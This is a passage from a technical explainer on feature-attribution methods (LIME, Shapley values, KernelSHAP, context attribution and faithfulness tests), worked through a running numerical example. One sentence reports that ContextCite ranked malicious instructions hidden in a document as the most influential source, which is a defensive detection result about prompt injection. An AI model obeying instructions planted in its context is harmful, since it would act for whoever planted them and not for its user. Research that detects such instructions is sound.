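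Removing features one at a time also works poorly on real models with this kind of redundancy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words of any product review, so they knew which words mattered. A procedure that removed words one by one did badly on the trees because changing a single word often didn't change the prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered on both kinds of model.

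### LIME as an algorithm

LIME removes many features at once, in random combinations. For a photograph it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into d patches of similar pixels, and describe any altered version by a list z of d ones and zeros, where 1 means that the patch is intact and 0 that it is grey.
2. Draw N such lists at random. In the original version, the number of intact patches is random too.
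3. Run the network on each altered picture and record its output f(z).
4. Give each altered picture a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes all but the closest versions count for almost nothing.
5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, with at most K nonzero coefficients. These coefficients are the attribution.

The last step looks for the g that minimises

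Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how badly g imitates the network near the original picture. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero for up to K features and to infinity for more. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they chose them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refitted the chosen ones by least squares. In 2016, an explanation of a large image network took about ten minutes.

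For other kinds of data, only the replacement for a removed feature changes. In text, developers delete a word or put a placeholder in its position, and in tables they substitute a reference value or a random draw from a suitable distribution, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). The choice of features also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that if a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of image patches can show that.

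### Kernel width and random samples

The running example is small enough to work out exactly what the kernel width does. If each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the function becomes

f(z) = z1 + z2 − z1·z2 + z2·z3

Suppose LIME queries all eight on/off inputs once, with no limit on the number of features, and measures ordinary Euclidean distance. D² is then the number of missing features, and every missing feature multiplies the weight by exp(−1/σ²). The weighted fit is the same as if each feature were present independently with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). Under those conditions the best linear approximation to a product zi·zj is p·zi + p·zj − p². Substituting this for both products gives the coefficients

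(1 − p, 1, p)

With a very wide kernel, p is 1/2 and the attribution is (1/2, 1, 1/2). With σ = 1 it is about (0.27, 1, 0.73), and as the kernel narrows it approaches (0, 1, 1), the result of single removal. The width alone therefore determines whether x1 appears half as important as x2 or irrelevant. People use LIME when they don't know the shape of the model's decision surface. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly nonlinear model calls for a narrow kernel, but that setting a reasonable width without knowing that shape is difficult, if not impossible.

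Sampling adds a second source of variation. A picture with 50 patches has about 10¹⁵ on/off versions, so LIME has to use a small sample, which differs from run to run. Suppose two runs on the running example make four queries each. One draws the full input and the three inputs with one feature missing. A linear model fits these four points exactly, with coefficients (0, 1, 1). The other draws the baseline and the three inputs with one feature present, and gets (1, 1, 0). The coefficients of x1 and x3 are swapped, although every recorded output is correct.

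*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this instability by running LIME repeatedly on the same image and averaging the rank correlation between all pairs of runs. The score is 1 if every run ranks the patches identically. The two runs above would score −0.5. In *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, Slack (2022) showed two visibly different explanations of one image, the first from 200 altered copies and the second from 2,000. To address this, he reported a range for each coefficient and estimated how many copies a given precision requires. In his example, a 95% interval of width 0.01 required 7,634 copies.

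Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but no more accurate. Larger samples reduce the random variation, but they can't make a linear model fit a nonlinear function. On the running example, a linear fit that gives all eight inputs equal weight has no sampling error, yet it explains only 75% of the variance in the output. It predicts 1/2 both for x1 alone, where f is 1, and for x3 alone, where f is 0.

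### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine that all features start at the baseline and arrive one after another. Each arrival changes the output, and the arriving feature gets credit for the change. Since the credit depends on who arrived earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. The running example has six:

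| Order of arrival | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The changes in each row take the output from the baseline of 0 to the final value of 2, so each row sums to 2, and so does the average. The same argument proves completeness for Shapley values in general.

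The usual formula groups the orders by which features arrive before feature i. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, then

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x1, the sets are ∅, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}, with shares 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding x1 changes the output by 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

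An exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2^d subsets of the d features, which means about a million runs for 20 features and a billion for 30. One way to avoid this is to average over a random sample of feature orders.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found another way, which they called Kernel SHAP. They proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the exponential kernel with

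π(z) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose k)·k·(d − k) ]

where k is the number of features present. For k = 0 and k = d the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so the linear model has to match the output exactly at the baseline and at the input. In practice the program imposes these two matches as constraints and fits the rest. With four features, an input with one or three features present has weight 1/4, and an input with two has 1/8. The emphasis falls on inputs that are nearly empty or nearly complete, where a feature's effect is easiest to separate from the others'. LIME's kernel favours only the nearly complete ones.

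With three features, the six remaining inputs all get weight 1/3, and the fit gives the Shapley values (1/2, 1, 1/2). The equally weighted fit that explained 75% of the variance has the same coefficients because features in this function interact only in pairs, and both methods split a pair's joint effect evenly. The methods differ for the product z1·z2·z3, where the Shapley values are 1/3 each but an equally weighted fit gives 1/4 each, and its coefficients no longer add up to the difference in output. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that Shapley values accurately model the other on/off inputs. For the first function, they add up to exactly 2 at the input, yet they are wrong by 1/2 in four of the eight cases.

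Using every subset in the regression would still take exponentially many runs, so KernelSHAP samples them. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over sampled orders for two nonlinear decision trees. The estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. *Shapley Values* (2025) reports that when features don't interact, the estimates are exact as soon as the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the coefficients. *PolySHAP* (2026), which extends the regression with terms for combinations of features, recommends a sampling scheme that, for ordinary KernelSHAP, draws every subset size equally often. The number of subsets this scheme needs for a given error and chance of failure grows only slightly faster than the number of terms in the regression.

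### What "absent" means

The formula for Shapley values says nothing about how to compute v(S), since a network can't run on half an input. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the average output over all cases that share the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have their actual values ]

This conditional version requires a model of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to estimate. They therefore approximated it with the marginal version, which assumes that the features are independent and fills the gaps with values from other cases, regardless of the values already present. If one also assumes that the model is linear, one can fill the gaps from a single average input. Linearity is an odd assumption for a method that explains nonlinear models, but a single baseline is also defensible simply as a choice of comparison, which is how the running example uses it.

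Sarpong and Commey stress that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when features are independent. For example, suppose a model computes f(x1, x2) = x1, ignoring x2, and x2 is always a copy of x1 in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the average output is 1/2 when neither feature is known and the output is 1 when both are, so each version has 1/2 to divide between the two features.

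In the marginal version, learning x2 doesn't change the expected output, so the attributions are (1/2, 0). In the conditional version, learning that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, and the expected output rises to 1. Whichever feature is learned first then gets all the credit, and the attributions are (1/4, 1/4).

The conditional result correctly describes what x2 reveals about the output, but it is misleading about what the model uses. A lender checking whether a model relies on an applicant's sex should not want a positive number merely because sex correlates with income. Faithfulness concerns what the model does, so the marginal version fits it better. However, the marginal version creates impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the network's output for them may have little to do with its behaviour on real applicants. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises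 LIME for the same problem, since LIME's usual sampling also ignores dependence between features.

### One function, several rankings

All of the following attributions describe the running example at (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0).

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 2 | Response to a tiny change at the input |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | Average response while all features rise together, times the distance travelled |
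| Single removal | 0 | 1 | 1 | Loss when one feature goes and the others stay |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 | Average effect, mostly with few other features missing |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | Average change on arrival, over all orders |

The gradient ranks x3 first, Integrated Gradients ranks it second, and the Shapley values tie it with x1 for last. All of these numbers are correct. The square in x2·x3² affects gradients but not methods that only switch features on and off, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. If the formula had x3 instead of x3², the gradient would equal the result of single removal, (0, 1, 1), and Integrated Gradients would equal the Shapley values, (1/2, 1, 1/2).

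The remaining disagreement is over x1. The output would not have been lower without x1, so 0 is the right value for someone asking about that. But 0 would badly mislead a developer who wants to know whether the model can use x1 at all, and the Shapley value of 1/2 is more informative. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of local function approximation, in which the kind of simple model, the distribution of altered inputs and the measure of error together define the method. Changing any of them changes what the coefficients mean, so disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. However, a user who sees only two conflicting heatmaps cannot tell whether one is.

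### Global surrogates and distillation

To build a global surrogate, a developer runs the original model on many cases and trains a readable model, often a small decision tree, to predict the original's outputs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Engineers use it mainly to replace large networks with smaller ones that need less computing power, and these are usually no easier to read than the originals. Distillation explains the original model only when the new one is simple enough for a person to follow.

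In the running example, a tree with two levels gives the right output for all eight on/off inputs, while the best linear model explained 75% of the variance. The tree's output is x1 if x2 is absent and 1 + x3 if x2 is present. The tree doesn't divide credit among the features, but it shows that x1 matters only when x2 is absent, which no list of three numbers can show.

The tree is accurate only on the kind of input used to fit it. At (1, 1, 1/2), the true output is 1.25, but the tree can return only 1 or 2. Rudin's surrogate that used race had a similar weakness.

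A classifier is harder to approximate globally when its data has many dimensions. In the test with known important words, Ribeiro and colleagues also approximated the whole classifier with a smooth model and used that model's gradient as the explanation. The gradient recovered few of those words, probably because the data had too many dimensions.

Their own method gives a global view by showing people a small set of local explanations. The program scores each word by how much weight it carries across all explanations, then repeatedly adds the example that covers the most important words not yet shown. This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The user still has to infer the general pattern from a few examples.

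### Attributing an answer to its context

Language models often answer from documents placed in the prompt, and a reader may want to know which sentences an answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's idea to this problem, using the sentences of the context as features. It deletes about half of them at random, computes the probability that the model still gives its original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then converts the probabilities to log-odds, which aren't confined between 0 and 1, and fits a linear model to them with the lasso.

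The lasso suits the task because an answer usually depends on few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. In tests on summaries and question answering, scores from 32 deletions matched or beat those from attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

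These scores identify what caused an answer, which may differ from what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, while a conventional citation tool may find nothing that supports the answer.

A linear model works poorly when words depend on each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Scoring each word separately gives both "never" and "fails" positive sentiment, although deleting "never" alone turns the review negative. SPEX fits a surrogate that includes combinations of words, and it can handle about 1,000 features because only a few combinations matter much in practice. Its predictions of the effects of masking were up to 20% more faithful than those of additive scores. In the running example, adding z1·z2 and z2·z3 to the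 linear model would raise the explained variance from 75% to 100%.

For this extra accuracy, SPEX needs many runs, about 20,000 to find combinations of up to five among 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, noticed that when a large combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. Boosted trees, sums of many small decision trees, learn such patterns easily, and fitting them first cut the number of runs about tenfold. On four datasets, the tree-based fit kept improving with more runs after the linear fit had stopped. Butler and colleagues also note that SHAP values had done worse than a constant prediction in an earlier test of this kind. That test put SHAP at a disadvantage because it deleted features uniformly at random, which is also how the winning linear model got its training data, while the Shapley kernel concentrates on inputs with nearly all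 or nearly none of their features.

Other researchers have tried to lower the cost of the deletions themselves:

- Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn one surrogate for all prompts. It predicts the effect of a deletion from the model's attention weights, with a separate coefficient for each attention head. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but each later attribution takes less than half the time of one pass. It performed about as well as a surrogate fitted to each prompt, even on a model where simply averaging the attention weights gave poor results.
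- Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out effect at once by partly muting tokens in random combinations and combining the resulting gradients. They proved that the number of model calls depends on the permitted error and not on the length of the prompt, provided that the higher-order terms of the model's response shrink fast enough. Since the target is still leave-one-out, two sentences that state the same fact can both get a score near zero.
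- *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes an answer from a closed model and computes the scores on a smaller open one. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the scores describe how the small model reacts to deletions, and the closed model may react differently.

Shapley values would share the credit between duplicate sources, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds that computing them exactly is feasible only for small sets of about six documents. KernelSHAP can handle more, but it treats documents as independent, which is unrealistic when a search engine has retrieved them all for the same question.

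Many current models write intermediate reasoning before they answer. A sentence in the prompt may shape an early step, which then shapes the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that adding up only the prompt's direct influence on each word misses this indirect influence, and it instead traces influence through the intermediate text. Cohen-Wang and Chuang's method can score the reasoning steps as sources.

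Deleting text from the prompt can't remove what a model learnt in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three language models further on cybersecurity documents, then put passages from those documents into the prompt, mixed with passages the models had never seen. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after the extra training. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also added a rule that used the attribution scores to guess which passages a model already knew, and its best result was 52% correct, where chance is 50%.

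Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer can score near zero when the model already knows its content. Whether that is a fault depends on what the scores are used for. Like x1 in the running example, the passage could have produced the output but wasn't needed. A score near zero correctly predicts that deleting the passage would change nothing, and ContextCite is meant to withhold credit from the context when a model answers from memory. The score becomes a problem when software uses it to choose which evidence to show a reader, who may need that passage to check the answer.

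## What can be proved about attribution methods

The running example received five different attributions, all computed correctly. One way to choose among methods is to list properties that every attribution should have, called axioms, and find out which methods satisfy them. If only one method satisfies all the axioms, anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept that method.

### What the uniqueness theorems establish

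The usual axioms for Shapley values are completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Dummy requires zero attribution for a feature that never changes the output. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that always have the same effect. Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the attributions for each model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains why only Shapley values satisfy all four.

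The running example shows how the proof works. Its function is z1 + z2 − z1·z2 + z2·z3, where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. For the product z2·z3, x1 gets 0 by the dummy axiom, x2 and x3 get equal shares by symmetry, and each share is 1/2 by completeness. The other terms work the same way, and by linearity their attributions add, so x1 gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, x2 gets 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and x3 gets 1/2. Any function of on/off features is a weighted sum of such products, so the axioms determine its attributions uniquely.

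The proof assumes that the model has an output for every subset of features, so it doesn't show how to fill in values for the features left out. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several published ways of doing this that give very different results, and conclude that these differences make the uniqueness result meaningless.

They also show that the axioms can hold for the filled-in outputs but fail for the model itself. Suppose each of a patient's exact measurements occurs nowhere else in the training data. In the conditional version of Shapley values, learning any one measurement then identifies the patient, so the expected output becomes the model's actual output. The first feature revealed gets all the credit, so on average every feature gets the same amount, including features that the model ignores. On diabetes data, Sundararajan and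 Najmi trained a linear model that ignored seven of the ten features, and the conditional version still gave those seven nonzero attributions. Filling in missing features from a fixed baseline avoids this problem, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for that version. However, users must still choose the baseline, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral one.

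The original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients had a gap because the symmetry axiom constrains the path only when two features share both their baseline value and their actual value. A method could use a straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others, and still satisfy the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by also requiring that attributions stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep the same shape for every input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample to a different published claim, which failed because it did not account for paths that double back on themselves.

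Shapley values with a fixed baseline and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity, so the choice between them depends on less familiar axioms. For the product x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with a zero baseline, Shapley values give each feature half of the output. Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, so x1 gets 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the proportional division more equitable, but they expect other applications to need different axioms and doubt that a single best method exists.

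### Objections to the Shapley axioms

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question the linearity axiom. They cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom mathematically convenient and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, credit could be divided in other ways, such as equally among all features that have any effect. Linearity rules this out and gives sensible results when a model is a sum of separate effects, but it may not help with other models. If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, its expected output stays at zero until all of them are known, so every feature gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d, even if one has the value 100 and another 0.1.

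In the conditional version, adding a copy of a feature can change the attributions. Suppose a model returns 1 only when A and B are both 1, and each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the expected output is 1/4 with neither known, 1/2 with one known and 1 with both known, so each feature gets 3/8. Now add a third feature, C, that always equals B. The formulas of Kumar and colleagues then give 5/12 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. A now looks two and a half times as important as B, although the model's predictions haven't changed. An audit for discrimination could therefore give different results depending on whether the auditor lists a sensitive feature's exact proxy separately.

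Another line of criticism uses a definition from logic, in which a feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. For example, if a model returns 1 when x1 or x2 is 1, and the input is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the value of x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. But if all four possible inputs are equally likely, x2 has a Shapley value of −1/8. This value is calculated correctly, because learning that x2 is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when x1 is unknown, but it would mislead someone who took it to mean that x2 helped guarantee this decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

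### Attributions and behaviour near the input

People often use attributions to learn what a model would do if a feature changed. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that one cannot, in general, answer such questions using Shapley values or Integrated Gradients.

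They ask how the output responds when one feature of a fixed input x moves by up to a small distance δ. The user has to decide between two candidate behaviours, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attribution.

This is a hypothesis test in which the user's rule sets a probability of answering "falls" for every possible attribution. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models that fall. A good rule therefore has to work for every model under consideration. Guessing without using the attribution always gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1. For example, always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both.

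The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here needs to hold only for a model that adds up separate functions of single features, where each feature must get the attribution that its own function would give it. The theorem also assumes a rich class of models. Whatever the behaviour near x, the class must contain models that behave that way near x and follow any simple piecewise linear course further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Finally, the baseline has to lie at least partly outside the small neighbourhood, as a black image normally does. Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

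specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Completeness and linearity give that feature the output at x minus the output at the baseline, and every other feature zero. The model's curve can stay the same near x while changing elsewhere to give any output at the baseline. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have exactly the same attributions. If the user answers "falls" with probability p after seeing these attributions, the answer is correct with probability 1 − p for the rising model and p for the falling one. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − p, and sensitivity is at most p.

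The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², explained at x = 1 with baseline 0, are such a pair.

| | f(x) = x | g(x) = 4x − 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at x = 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

Both functions gain one unit between the baseline and the input, and the attribution correctly measures that gain. But g peaks at x = 2/3 and is falling at x = 1, so an applicant who raised x because its attribution was positive would lower her score under g. Kumar and colleagues had published a similar case, the score 2 − (x − 1)², where a person already at the peak gets a positive Shapley value.

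An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. The function x − x² is 0 at both 0 and 1, so x gets an attribution of zero at 1, even though a small increase in x from 1 lowers the output by about the same amount. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not establish this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

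### Whether trained networks behave this badly

The proof needs only one misleading pair of models, and training doesn't select for misleading models, so a defender of these methods can reply that the worst case is rare.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer by averaging over models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, each explained at x = 1. For n = 2 and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and variance 3/4, the attribution is a/4 − 1, which is positive only if a exceeds 4. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive if a exceeds 1/2. The signs therefore disagree for about 31% of the models. These random parabolas were not designed to deceive, but they differ from real networks.

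They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were sets of small images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether attributions could predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

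Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tasks with tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds small random noise did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough that the gradient at one point indicates how the network behaves nearby. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

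These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, at least for small networks and for questions about small changes. The image experiments are weaker evidence about how heatmaps are used, because they tested the effect of single pixels, whereas someone reading a heatmap usually wants to know about a whole region, such as the dog or the lawn.

### Questions that do have answers

The gradient is 1 for f and −2 for g, so it shows how each responds to very small changes, which the attribution could not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can separate models that barely respond to a small enough change from models that respond clearly. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the models can curve. For example, the constant function 1 and the function 1 + 1,000,000·(x − 1)² both have a gradient of zero at x = 1, but at x = 1.01 the constant is still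 1 and the other function is 101.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves a general theorem about this trade-off. The paper treats eight methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, as ways of fitting a linear model to the network over some set of altered inputs. An explanation can be accurate on one such set, but there is always another on which its error is at least the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For g, the tangent at 1 is 3 − 2x, which is accurate close to 1 but gives 3 at the baseline, where g is 0. The line through the baseline and the input is correct at both points but slopes the wrong way at 1. The paper therefore advises users to decide which altered inputs matter before they compare methods. It also recommends methods that recover a linear model exactly.

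Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. They start with all the functions the model could be and keep those that match the model's output at the input x. From these, they keep only the functions that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, where complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

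By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because functions with the same value and slope at one point can differ in almost any way elsewhere. Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if the developer guarantees limits on the model's slope and curvature, and Shapley values become informative if the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues also prove that a gradient can become informative if the developer guarantees that it holds throughout a region around x. They conclude that without such additions, local explanations are meaningless for auditors and hardly suitable for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. The proofs do not require so strong a conclusion, because an applicant may need only one fact about her own case, and the gradient of −2 supplies one even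 though it reveals little about g as a whole.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. One more run, at x = 1.1, shows that g falls. They also consider a harder case, in which ten pixels might contain a watermark and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and give no false alarms. Limiting how fast the output can change does not exempt Shapley values or Integrated Gradients from the impossibility proof. But the number of runs needed for direct queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so they suit a precise question about a few features, not a general search for whatever the model relies on.

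### Correlated features and unstable rankings

Correlated features cause a different problem when a developer retrains a model. If income and spending rise and fall together in the data, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on spending.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their Shapley values. Suppose that one model relies more on feature j than on feature k, and an equally good model does the reverse. A stable ranking, meaning one that is the same for both models, cannot be faithful to both if it decides every pair, because whichever of j and k it puts first, it is wrong about one of the models. The proof checker Lean has verified this argument, which needs no assumption about the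 type of model or the attribution method.

The importance of this argument depends on how often good models disagree. Caraker and colleagues' data come mostly from gradient-boosted trees. They trained 50 such models on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two measurements of size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and 48% of the pairs of models ranked them in opposite orders. But correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Another two features had a correlation of 0.82 but changed places only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important.

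Of all feature pairs, 37% changed places more than 10% of the time. Some of this came from using different test data for each model, and with a fixed test set the share was 23%. In a test with 20 small neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable by the same criterion. Random sampling in KernelSHAP could explain only a small part of that, since repeated runs on one fixed network made 11% of pairs unstable. The paper's theory is conditional or conjectural for neural networks, so it doesn't establish how far the result extends to large ones.

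Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over retrained models. This makes the ranking more stable and gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores, but it can take many models. With averages over 25 models, perimeter and area still swapped ranks 30% of the time. The average also describes a group of models instead of the one in use. A lender who refuses an applicant must give reasons based on the model that made the decision, and if a retrained model relies on different features, its attributions should differ. For a medical researcher who wants to know whether perimeter or area matters more, the reversals are a warning not to rely on one model.

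### Models with exact explanations

Rudin's proposal to use models that people can read avoids many of these problems. The theorem about behaviour near x doesn't apply to a linear model or a short list of rules, because such models can't combine arbitrary behaviour near x with arbitrary behaviour elsewhere. Anyone can work out from the rules how a change in age would affect the prediction. Correlated features remain a problem, since two equally accurate lists of rules may use different features.

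Others want to keep the power of neural networks. In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) point to the disagreements between explainers and call for networks that are interpretable by design, rather than a return to traditional readable models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs describes a large-scale attempt, its language model Steerling-8B. The model has a layer of named concepts just before the output, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unnamed part of the model's representation. Training regularly hides tokens from the model, so a hidden token also provides a baseline that the model has learnt to handle.

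The Guide Labs team trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer made models slightly less capable, a common objection to such designs, but that the loss did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This second comparison is weaker evidence about the layer's effect, because those models also differ in training computation. The layer makes up 4% of the model at 8 billion parameters, and the team expects, by extrapolation, that it would make up less than 1% of the largest models.

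There is also a dispute about what an exact sum explains. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that the labels people give to learnt concepts are subjective, so a sum of such concepts may be hard to interpret. Their own networks, called PiNets, use the pixels themselves and compute a separate set of coefficients for each picture:

output = constant + Σ ci(x)·xi

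One version classified artificial pictures of shapes accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The coefficients produced the output, so they were faithful in a narrow sense, but they were of little use to a person. Versions with a component better suited to images located the shapes much more reliably, so how meaningful an exact explanation was depended on the design of the rest of the network.

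An exact sum can also leave the applicant's question unanswered. A PiNet could compute g(x) = 4x − 3x² as (4 − 3x)·x, where 4 − 3x is the coefficient. At x = 1 this coefficient is 1, the same as for f(x) = x, so both networks would give the exact explanation 1·1 = 1. Under g, however, a higher x would lower the score. To learn this, the applicant would need to know how the coefficient changes with x, and a PiNet computes the coefficient with a neural network.

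## Automated tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Proofs show what an attribution method can't guarantee, but a developer still has to decide whether to believe a particular heatmap. Comparing methods is a poor guide because they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have therefore designed automated tests that need neither human readers nor a known correct explanation. Some tests change the input and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Others change the network and check whether the explanation changes too.

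### Deleting and restoring features

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the top features really support the output, it should fall early. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise early. To turn a deletion curve into a single number, a program can average the drops over L removals:

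average drop = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k features) ], for k = 0 to L

For insertion, it can average the outputs. Higher is better in both cases.

In the running example, Integrated Gradients and LIME with σ = 1 both rank the features x2, x3, x1. Shapley values tie x1 with x3, so a program could remove either x1 or x3 second.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average drop | Outputs during insertion | Average output |
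|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x3, x1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 5/4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 5/4 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |

Each order scores better on one of the two tests. Once x2 is removed, x3 has nothing to multiply and only x1 keeps the output up, so removing x1 next gives the better deletion score. While x2 is present, x1 adds nothing, so restoring x3 next gives the better insertion score.

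For text, an explanation is often just a set of words R, without scores. Two measures apply to such a set:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R), where higher is better
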